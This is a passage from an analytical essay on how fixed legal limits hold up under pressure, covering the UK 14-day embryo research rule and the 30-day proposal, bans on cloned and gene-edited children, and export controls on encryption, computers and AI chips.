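For 25 years the rule barely constrained researchers, because no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for much more than a week. Researchers were satisfied with a limit "far beyond what was actually possible", according to MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*. In 2005 a House of Commons committee called Warnock's approach the most ethically sound and pragmatic solution (Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies*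 (2005)). Parliament kept the limit when it amended the Act in 2008. The limit faced little pressure in those years, so its survival is weak evidence that time limits can withstand it.

In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. The embryos attached to the dish and kept organising themselves without maternal tissue. Both teams then destroyed the embryos. The law bound the Cambridge team, but the New York team was following guidelines, so the limit also held where it was voluntary.

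Calls to extend the 14-day limit began at once. In the week the results came out, the British philosopher John Harris argued for a 21-day limit, according to BioEdge. A Nuffield workshop that December found no clear case for a change, partly because research on the second week of embryo development had barely begun.

The scientific argument for a longer limit concerns the two weeks or so after day 14, which researchers call the "black box". Organs begin to form in this period, but they have very little tissue from it to study. From about day 28 researchers can use tissue from miscarriages and abortions, though it is hard to get. Research on living embryos might help to explain miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida, a condition in which the neural tube fails to close. But it is uncertain how closely an embryo in a dish would resemble one in the womb at that age, according to the Nuffield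 Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025).

Official advice has since moved towards extending the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines laboratories in many countries follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and suggested case-by-case review wherever national law permits the work and the public broadly supports it. In Korobkin's terms, the society replaced a fixed rule with an open standard. British law did not change, but the new guidelines mattered more in the United States, where the limit had only ever been guidance.

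In 2023, the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a fixed limit of 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. The HFEA also recommended 28 days in 2024 (PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said in an HFEA statement that the decision was a matter for Parliament.

### The 30-day recommendation

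On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) concluded that extending the limit to a maximum of 30 days was ethically justified. The extra time would let scientists study the closing of the neural tube and the first stages of organ formation. Anyone who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a specific time limit for their project, which the HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce as a condition of the licence. The council also wants a clear limit in law, an expectation of public benefit and continued strong oversight.

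This proposal combines a fixed rule with an open standard. An embryologist who needs 19 days to answer a question should get a licence for about that long, but nobody could get a licence for 31 days, whatever benefits they claimed.

More than 200 people took part in the public discussions behind the recommendation. Most of the roughly 100 people at the main event, a citizens' summit, supported a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it, according to Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). They also said that research should never reach the point where an embryo can feel pain. The earliest limit suggested on the basis of pain in 1984 was the point where the neural tube begins to close. A 30-day embryo is past that point but probably months away from feeling anything.

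Scientists' reactions were mostly favourable. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* quotes Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, who welcomed the extension provided that review is robust. Norah Fogarty of King's College London said that 30 days would let researchers observe the stages at which congenital conditions arise. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, was much more critical, arguing that the public hears about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most and that earlier promises of stem-cell cures now seem exaggerated.

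Nobody has yet shown that most people want a 30-day limit. Right To Life UK called the plan "extreme and inhumane" in a piece republished as LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026). It complained, correctly, that the summit never voted on a 30-day limit. It also cited a 2023 HFEA consultation in which 4,429 of 4,563 members of the public (97 percent) opposed a change that would have made the limit easier to alter. However, people chose whether to respond, and campaigners urged their supporters to do so. A 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people is better evidence of general opinion. It found 48 percent in favour of 28 days, 19 percent for keeping the limit and 10 percent for banning embryo research, but it is nine years old and almost a quarter of respondents did not know.

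### Embryos that were never fertilised

Scientists can now use stem cells to make structures that resemble embryos, without an egg or sperm. A rule that counts days from fertilisation does not work for these embryo models, because they are made without fertilisation. Their age in days is also a poor guide to their development, since a model can skip the early stages. In 2023 a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that after eight days resembled a 14-day embryo.

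To allow for new kinds of embryo, the Act lets British ministers extend its definition to other entities containing human DNA if Parliament approves. In 2003 Britain's highest court ruled that the Act covered embryos made by cloning, although its text then described embryos as the product of fertilisation. But British regulators treat current embryo models as outside the Act. Under a voluntary code published in 2024, a committee agrees a time limit for each project, and no one may place a model in a womb.

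Australian law treats any entity with a human genome as an embryo if it could develop as far as the primitive streak, however it was made. In 2021 the country's regulator decided that one type of embryo model met this test. This definition is harder to evade than a limit counted in days, but it requires regulators to judge whether a model could develop that far, and the experiment that would show this may be the one they are deciding whether to allow.

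The International Society for Stem Cell Research has asked since 2025 for oversight and a defined end point for all three-dimensional models. Naomi Moris and colleagues have suggested an ethical framework for the research, which Starr (2026) describes in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* France may revise its rules in its next bioethics law, according to Willows (2026) in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*.

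In its 2025 briefing, the Nuffield Council considers embryo models unlikely ever to replace embryos, because scientists have to check the models against real embryos. If so, better models will increase the pressure for a longer limit rather than remove it, since scientists can't check a model of a 20-day embryo without having studied a real one.

### Is this a slippery slope?

The dissenters of 1984 predicted that "limitations on the time and type of research would be eroded". They were right about the type of research, because in 2001 Parliament allowed scientists to use embryos for new purposes, including research into serious diseases. They were also right that the time limit would come under pressure, but 42 years after their prediction the legal limit is still 14 days.

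The timing of the pressure is awkward for supporters of an extension, because scientists accepted the limit when they could not culture embryos for that long and began asking for a longer one as soon as they approached it. Smajdor wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint or only a symbol of what the public would accept. The bioethicist Sarah Chan interprets the rule more favourably, as a regulatory "fence" where society stops to look at the evidence before deciding whether to go on. On that view, a review in 2026 serves the rule's purpose.

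One way to choose between these interpretations is to ask whether the reason for the new limit would also justify a later one. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, would base the limit on the period when embryos are crucial for research, the first four or five weeks, when other tissue is very hard to obtain. That reason mostly stops applying at about the proposed limit. The hope of reducing miscarriages and disease still applies after it, because scientists could also learn something useful from a 40-day embryo. The recommended limit has already risen from 28 to 30 days in two years, to allow a better view of the neural tube.

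If Parliament votes to extend the limit to 30 days, the 14-day rule will have lasted only until the first real pressure to change it. But scientists will have obeyed the rule while arguing for a longer limit, and legislators will have changed it in public. That would be much more orderly than ATF's reversal on bump stocks.

How Parliament changes the limit may matter more than the number of days it chooses. In 2023 the HFEA proposed letting ministers alter such limits by regulation, without a new Act. Members of Parliament can normally approve or reject regulations but not amend them, and they spend far less time on regulations than on bills. Extending the limit to 30 days by Act would leave the next extension just as hard to obtain, while a power to change the limit by regulation would make every later extension easier.

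## Bans on a final step: cloned and gene-edited children

Many countries let scientists clone or edit a human embryo in a dish but make it a crime to place that embryo in a womb. The ban leaves the earlier steps to other rules, such as the 14-day limit on growing embryos. It is simple to apply, because someone has either transferred an embryo to a womb or not. Its weakness is that once a laboratory has legally made an embryo that looks healthy, starting a pregnancy requires no new technology, only a transfer that any fertility clinic can perform.

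### Dolly and the British Act of 2001

Scientists clone mammals by somatic cell nuclear transfer. They remove an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA, and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. A chemical or an electric pulse then makes the egg divide as though a sperm had fertilised it. In reproductive cloning, a woman would carry the embryo to term, and the child would in effect be a much younger identical twin of the person who gave the cell. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo after about five days, which destroys it. Both begin with the creation of a cloned embryo, so a law that bans only reproductive cloning has to allow that step and prohibit starting a pregnancy with the embryo.

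In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The team had made 277 cloned eggs to get one lamb. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks, and in January 1998 a group of European governments signed the first binding international ban on cloning people.

On 15 November 2001, the High Court ruled that Britain's 1990 embryo law did not cover embryos made without fertilisation, such as clones. The government had assumed that it did, and that the HFEA could therefore license research on cloned embryos and refuse to license a pregnancy. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, had challenged that assumption. As Klotzko explains in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain*, the ruling removed both the legal basis for research cloning and the means of prohibiting reproductive cloning.

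Parliament passed a new law within three weeks, and the House of Commons completed every stage in one day, according to the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). The Act created a single offence, placing in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years. It did not regulate research. Until an appeal court reversed the High Court's ruling in January 2002, British scientists could clone embryos without a licence as long as nobody tried to start a pregnancy.

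### The vote at the United Nations

Governments came close to a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* dates the first proposal for a treaty to 2001, and Singapore's delegate said in 2005 that every country still wanted reproductive cloning banned. But the United States, Costa Rica and others would accept only a ban on all human cloning, while Britain, China, Japan and others wanted to keep research cloning legal.

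Supporters of a total ban objected on moral grounds that a law against only implanting cloned embryos lets scientists create them and then, in effect, requires their destruction. Nigeria's delegate called it a paradox to sacrifice one life to serve another. Supporters also argued that a ban on implantation alone would be hard to enforce once laboratories held stocks of cloned embryos, because embryo transfer happens in private and looks like ordinary fertility treatment. Governments that opposed a total ban did not regard a five-day embryo as a person, and they hoped its stem cells would lead to treatments.

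On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to ban every form of human cloning "inasmuch as" cloning conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Several delegates said they voted against the text because it could be read as a total ban (United Nations, 2005). Britain, South Korea and others pointed out that the declaration was not binding and said it would not change their policies. Even Norway, which banned both kinds of cloning at home, voted against it because there was no consensus.

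The dispute over whether to ban research cloning as well prevented a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which no government defended. Supporters of a total ban may not have seen this as a loss, since a treaty limited to reproductive cloning would have implied that research cloning was acceptable. But holding out for the wider ban was a mistake for anyone who mainly wanted to prevent cloned children.

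### American law on cloning

Congress divided in the same way. The House passed a ban on all human cloning in July 2001, but the Senate did not. Pew Charitable Trusts described rival bills that would all have banned reproductive cloning but differed over research, and Congress enacted none of them. The United States therefore has no federal law against cloning a person, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains that anyone attempting it would need its permission.

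The Guttmacher Institute counted five states that passed their own cloning laws between 1997 and early 2002, and those laws already differed on research cloning. By 2015, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015), seven states clearly banned both reproductive and research cloning, and ten, including California and New Jersey, banned only reproductive cloning. Most states had neither ban. Congress has refused since 1996 to fund research that creates or destroys human embryos, but scientists may use private money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CRISPR Gene Editing Research in Embryos Generates Scientific and Ethics Debate*.

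### Why nobody has cloned a child

No one is known to have cloned a human being. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

For the first 15 years, scientists had little success cloning human embryos, even in a dish. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had fabricated the results. A team in Oregon succeeded in 2013. By then most laboratories had less use for the technique, because researchers had learned in 2007 to turn human skin cells into very similar stem cells without an embryo. Few scientists now do the research that governments fought over at the UN, though it stayed legal in many countries.

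Monkey experiments are the best guide to how dangerous a pregnancy with a cloned human embryo would be. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two healthy macaques, cloned from fetal cells by a version of the method used to make Dolly. The team had transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. When it used cells from adult monkeys, 181 embryos in 42 surrogates led to only two live births, and both infants soon died. In 2024 a Chinese team reported a healthy cloned rhesus monkey, after replacing the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta. Similar results in humans would mean dozens of failed pregnancies, and probably some dying babies, for each healthy clone.

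Law cannot be the whole explanation, because some countries and many American states had no specific ban. Professional norms mattered too. A doctor who tried to clone a child would have needed embryologists, egg donors and surrogates, and would have lost any standing among colleagues. But norms and laws have not stopped companies from openly selling cloned dogs, cats and horses. Some customers will pay for the many failed attempts that animal cloning requires.

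Few people have a strong reason to want a cloned child. Most infertile couples can use their own or donated eggs and sperm with medical help, and a clone would be genetically related to only one of them. Danger and weak demand would probably have kept human cloning very rare even without a law. The ban has held, but that is weak evidence that banning a final step can restrain something people badly want.

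### He Jiankui's experiment

Gene editing has tested such bans more than cloning has. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, told a summit in Hong Kong that he had helped produce the first gene-edited babies, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. A third gene-edited child was born the following year.

He Jiankui had recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He injected their newly fertilised eggs with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene called CCR5. HIV usually enters cells through the protein this gene makes, and people who inherit a particular broken version of it are highly resistant to the virus. The cuts did not reproduce that version, so nobody knew whether the girls would be resistant. The girls did not need the treatment either, because clinics can already wash a father's sperm to prevent him from infecting his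 child.

Chinese rules from 2003 banned clinics from altering the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, but the rules carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court instead convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also found that his team had forged ethics documents. The offence was designed for people who treat patients without a medical qualification, so it would have been hard to apply to a licensed fertility specialist who did the same thing.

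China closed this gap with an amendment to its criminal code that took effect in March 2021. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* quotes the new offence, which covers implanting edited or cloned human embryos in people or animals. The maximum sentence is seven years.

The case supports the complaint that a ban on a final step is hard to police. No inspector discovered the pregnancy. Several American scientists had heard about the plan, and at least one knew that a woman was pregnant, but none made it public. It became public because a journalist found the trial's registration documents and because He Jiankui wanted credit. Someone who preferred secrecy might have escaped notice for years. But his punishment seems to have made other scientists more cautious. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, reports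 that some scientists privately favour editing embryos but are mostly too timid to say so, and are "no doubt mindful" of his fate.

### The moratorium call and the new companies

Heritable editing means changing an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. The gene therapies now in use alter only a patient's body cells, such as blood cells. A survey reported in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

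In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. One of their experts, Bruce Levine, said that scientists lacked the tools to make it safe "now and for at least the next 10 ...", according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). The groups also asked governments to strengthen their bans and to restrict access to the necessary equipment and materials. Restricting access would go beyond a ban on the final step, because research laboratories use the same equipment.

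The organisations have an interest of their own, because their members develop therapies for patients who are already ill, and they worry that a scandal over edited babies would damage trust in the whole field. This does not make their safety argument wrong. An editing tool can cut in the wrong place, or change only some of an embryo's cells, so that a test on a few cells misses the faulty ones. ISCT, one of the three groups, lists a June 2026 news report that base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA, corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others.

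The ten-year moratorium might last longer than planned. In November 2025 the groups said that any attempt in people should wait for safety data from several generations of primates, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Macaques take about four years to mature, so a three-generation study would take most of the ten years even if it began at once.

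The November statement was a response to new companies. Bootstrap Bio, a California company then about 18 months old, was raising money in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). It ran out of funds and stopped work later that year. Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur who had been in a relationship with He Jiankui, announced Manhattan Genomics in August 2025. It closed after about four months, when Tie and her cofounder, Eriona Hysolli, fell out over a separate company in the Cayman Islands, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. A third company, Preventive, appeared in October 2025 with $30 million. Its investors include Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong, according to Fortune (2025).

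In March 2026 Tie started again with Origin Genomics, which says it is focused solely on research for now. By September the company was arguing that the benefits of its technique could outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

One company ran out of money and the other broke up in a quarrel, so neither closure shows that the law worked. But Bootstrap's chief executive said that promising laboratory results had not attracted enough investors. A ban on the final step probably also makes the legal research harder to fund, because it removes the product that such a company hopes to sell.

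### Changes in the law in 2026

Japan made the clearest change. Its *Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques* (2000) bans implanting cloned embryos and several kinds of embryo that mix human and animal cells. It did not cover gene-edited embryos. Guidelines forbade implanting them, but Science Japan notes that breaking the guidelines carried no penalty. In July 2026 parliament made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Researchers may still edit embryos to study disease if they submit a plan and wait 60 days, during which the government can object, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*.

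Britain avoided this problem by rewriting its ban in 2008. The new law describes the embryos that clinics may use and forbids all others.

| Law | What nobody may place in a womb | Covers clones | Covers edited embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2000 | Clones and human-animal mixtures | Yes | No |
| Britain, 2001 | Embryos made other than by fertilisation | Yes | Not if editing follows fertilisation |
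| Britain, 2008 | Anything except an embryo made by fertilisation, with its DNA unaltered | Yes | Yes |
| China, 2021 | Cloned or edited embryos | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, 2026 | Edited embryos, and those made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells | No, but the 2000 Act does | Yes |

The British definition of 2008 covered CRISPR four years before scientists turned it into an editing tool, because it lists the permitted embryos and makes any new kind illegal by default. A list of forbidden embryos would need updating as new techniques appeared. Harmless or valuable new techniques are also illegal until legislators act, but this drawback is tolerable here because ordinary fertility treatment needs only one kind of embryo.

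The United States bans gene-edited babies indirectly. Doctors need the FDA's permission to test a new treatment on people, and every year since 2015 Congress has attached a condition, known as a rider, to the agency's budget. The rider forbids the FDA to consider a trial with an embryo "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification", so the agency cannot approve one. Scientists who wanted to drop the rider argued that the FDA could then judge such trials as it judges trials of any other therapy, according to Scientific American. In 2019 a House committee restored the rider by voice vote after an earlier draft had left it out (Advisory Board, 2019).

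The House again passed a budget bill containing the rider in June 2026. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, suggest this may be a step towards tighter limits, but it mostly repeats what Congress has done for a decade. The rider's weakness is that it needs renewing every year and lapses if Congress leaves it out once, whereas opponents of the British ban would have to get a new law through Parliament.

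Tie has also suggested getting around federal rules through "Right to Try" laws, under which some states let patients take experimental treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). This seems unlikely to work, because a state cannot waive the FDA's requirements.

South Africa's 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing that some readers took as permitting it. The country's ethics council withdrew the section in 2025, and a public consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

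### Mitochondrial donation as a deliberate exception

Britain made an exception for mitochondrial disease, although legislators who fear that one exception to a ban will lead to others often resist making any. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal illness, and screening embryos does not help a woman whose eggs all carry a high level of the fault.

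In the method used in Newcastle, doctors fertilise one of the mother's eggs and one from a donor. They then remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. Cloning also uses nuclear transfer, but here the DNA comes from a newly fertilised egg, so the child inherits nuclear DNA from both parents, as usual, and mitochondria from the donor. The change is heritable because a daughter will pass those mitochondria on to her children.

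The 2008 law let ministers permit such embryos by regulation, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. This power was much narrower than the HFEA's later proposal to let ministers alter limits in general. After scientific reviews and a public consultation, the House of Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The HFEA must approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the first eight births. The doctors could not detect the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the babies, and the other three had levels well below those thought to cause disease.

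Parliament has not widened the exception so far. More than ten years after the vote, British clinics still may not implant an embryo with edited nuclear DNA. This is decent evidence against the claim that one exception leads to the end of the whole ban, although the treatment has so few patients that it creates little pressure for further exceptions.

The American rider contains no such exception. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor announced the birth of a boy after a similar procedure. The doctor had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico. A ban on a final step is unusually easy to avoid in this way, since only that step has to take place abroad.

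### The demand for edited children

Unlike cloning, heritable editing could spare a child a serious disease. Lucas Harrington, the head of Preventive, thinks it could become "one of the most important health technologies of the century" if it proves safe (Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*).

For now, few couples need embryo editing. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene for a disease such as cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of having the disease, so a clinic can test several and transfer one without it. Screening fails only when every embryo would be affected, for example because both parents have the disease, or when a couple produces too few embryos to choose from. *Gene-edited babies are the future* raises the question of why anyone would develop a risky and illegal product when screening already exists. Tie answers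 that correcting genes is "much more effective" than screening, but it is hard to see how that could be true for most single-gene diseases.

The number of couples whom screening cannot help may grow. Gene therapy now keeps more people with inherited diseases alive and well, but it does not change their eggs or sperm. If two treated patients with the same disease have children together, all of the children could inherit it. Some customers would also want taller or cleverer children, and that market could be far larger, but these traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, and no one can safely edit even one.

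Heritable editing has produced three known children, while cloning has produced none despite a head start of more than 20 years. Stronger demand for editing is one likely reason, but editing an embryo is also much easier than cloning one, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference is due to demand.

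## Export controls on dual-use goods, encryption and computers

Export controls restrict who may receive a product, usually without stopping people at home from making and using it. An American company may sell a precise machine tool to a carmaker in Ohio but not to a missile factory in Iran. Governments separate permitted from prohibited exports using a list of controlled items, licence decisions that depend on the buyer, and a catch-all control for unlisted goods.

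### Lists, licences and catch-all controls

Many entries on a control list set a technical threshold, because the dangerous and ordinary versions of a product often differ only in size, speed or precision. Fermenters, the tanks in which laboratories grow microbes, generally need an export licence if they hold 20 litres or more. The exporter applies to its own government, which considers the destination, the buyer and the stated use. The government would normally approve a 200-litre fermenter for a vaccine company in Canada but refuse one for a company linked to a weapons programme.

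Under a catch-all control, exporters also need a licence for unlisted goods if they know or suspect that the buyer plans a forbidden use. Governments began adopting such rules around 1990, after Iraq had equipped its weapons programmes partly with unlisted goods. Like the general-purpose criterion, a catch-all control covers products that nobody has invented yet. But because it depends on what the exporter knows, it could reward sellers for not asking questions. American rules therefore treat awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out.

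Controls by one country achieve little if another country sells the same goods, so the main exporters coordinate their lists in four groups:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 test, has 48 members and covers nuclear material, reactors and related equipment.
- The Australia Group dates from 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Its 42 countries and the European Union control the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.
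- The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 has 35 members. Its strictest rules apply to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 has 42 members and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including computers and encryption. It replaced a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc.

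None of the four regimes is a treaty, and each member issues its own licences. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia belongs to all except the Australia Group, and India to all except the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside all four, though Israel says it follows their lists.

In 2002 the Australia Group lowered the size at which it controls fermenters from 100 litres to 20, because it had come to worry about terrorists as well as armies. Controls on encryption and computers, by contrast, came under pressure to loosen as once-rare products became common.

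### The 40-bit limit on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, the US government classed encryption products as munitions, so exporting them required the kind of licence used for weapons. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to quick export approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Presumably the NSA could try every value but most other eavesdroppers could not.

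Software companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape's web browser had 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for foreigners. Lotus gave foreign users of its Notes software 64-bit keys, but attached 24 bits of each key in a form that only the NSA could read, so the agency had to search only the remaining 40 bits.

People outside the NSA could soon break the encryption that the limit allowed. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a Netscape message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly with idle office workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow 56-bit exports under certain conditions, but in 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

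The Clinton administration had already proposed a different approach, the Clipper chip, in 1993. The chip would have put strong 80-bit encryption in telephones, while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could have obtained both halves and listened to calls. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the police access and keep the encryption, and by 1996 the project had effectively ended.

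### Published code and the courts

Software was harder to contain than hardware because a single copy on the internet could be downloaded anywhere in the world. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, which quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The export rules exempted printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe later scanned similar printed code to rebuild the software legally.

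Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals panel decided in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The full appeals court set that decision aside to hear the case again, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that code is protected speech, but did not decide whether the controls were lawful. The lawsuits put pressure on the government but did not end the controls on their own.

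In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. People could post source code online if they notified the government. Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the courts. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the limit on key length was by then costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone who looked for it.

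The export limit on encryption keys also left a security problem at home. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use weak "export-grade" keys, which their software still supported 15 years after the limit ended. Vermeer advises caution about governing AI the way governments governed encryption, and concludes that non-physical assets are far harder to control than physical ones.

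### Computers and the rising ceiling

With computers, the government kept the control and repeatedly raised the threshold. It rated machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure that engineers calculated from the design. The strictest rules short of an embargo applied to about 50 countries, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Civilian buyers there could import computers up to these ceilings without an individual licence:

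| Date of announcement | Ceiling (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The ceiling rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to newer designs. It set the new ceiling at 0.75 units and had raised it to 29 by 2018.

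Each increase in the performance limit was reasonable, since a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 with pictures of tanks, because the desktop computer was fast enough to fall under controls meant for supercomputers. Buyers could also link many legal machines into a cluster that was faster than any single machine they were forbidden to import.

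A rising ceiling can keep foreign buyers some distance behind the best machines, but it cannot keep them below a fixed level of capability, which matters if the aim is to prevent a specific use. American scientists designed the first hydrogen bombs in the 1950s on computers far slower than a 1995 desktop, so no ceiling that allowed ordinary trade could have denied a government the computing power for a basic design.

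### AI chips and the rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked a new entry. The main measure, now called total processing performance, is a multiplication:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and so scores 4,992 (312 × 16). A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was a proxy for use in the large clusters that train AI models.

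Nvidia redesigned its chips to fail that condition:

| Chip | Performance score | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Position when Nvidia introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Unrestricted, until October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Just outside the 2022 rule |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Just outside the 2022 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Just outside the 2023 rule |

The H800 matched the calculating power of the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, but had slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange test, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips. One of the new limits began at a score of 2,400, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 calculated much more slowly than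 the H100 but could read its memory faster, which made it useful for running models after training.

Nvidia was legally complying with a published number, as the makers of bump stocks were. The 2023 rule still had an effect, because Nvidia had to give up far more performance to design around it than it did in 2022.

The US government then changed which chips it would allow companies to sell to China. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025, and in August agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China at half the amount shipped to American customers, which makes the rule closer to a quota than a technical ceiling. Buyers must also screen their own customers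 to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Restricted chips have reached China in large numbers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimates their total power draw at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips.

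Criminal cases provide smaller but firmer numbers. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its workers had relabelled some of them with a made-up company's name. The announcement came the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales.

A much larger case, involving the data-centre company Megaspeed, is unresolved. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled an investigation into possible diversion (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*).

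Chinese companies that could not buy a chip legally could, without smuggling any, still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Inspectors counting chips at their declared addresses would not have detected this, because no chips were missing.

### The diffusion rule and US policy in 2026

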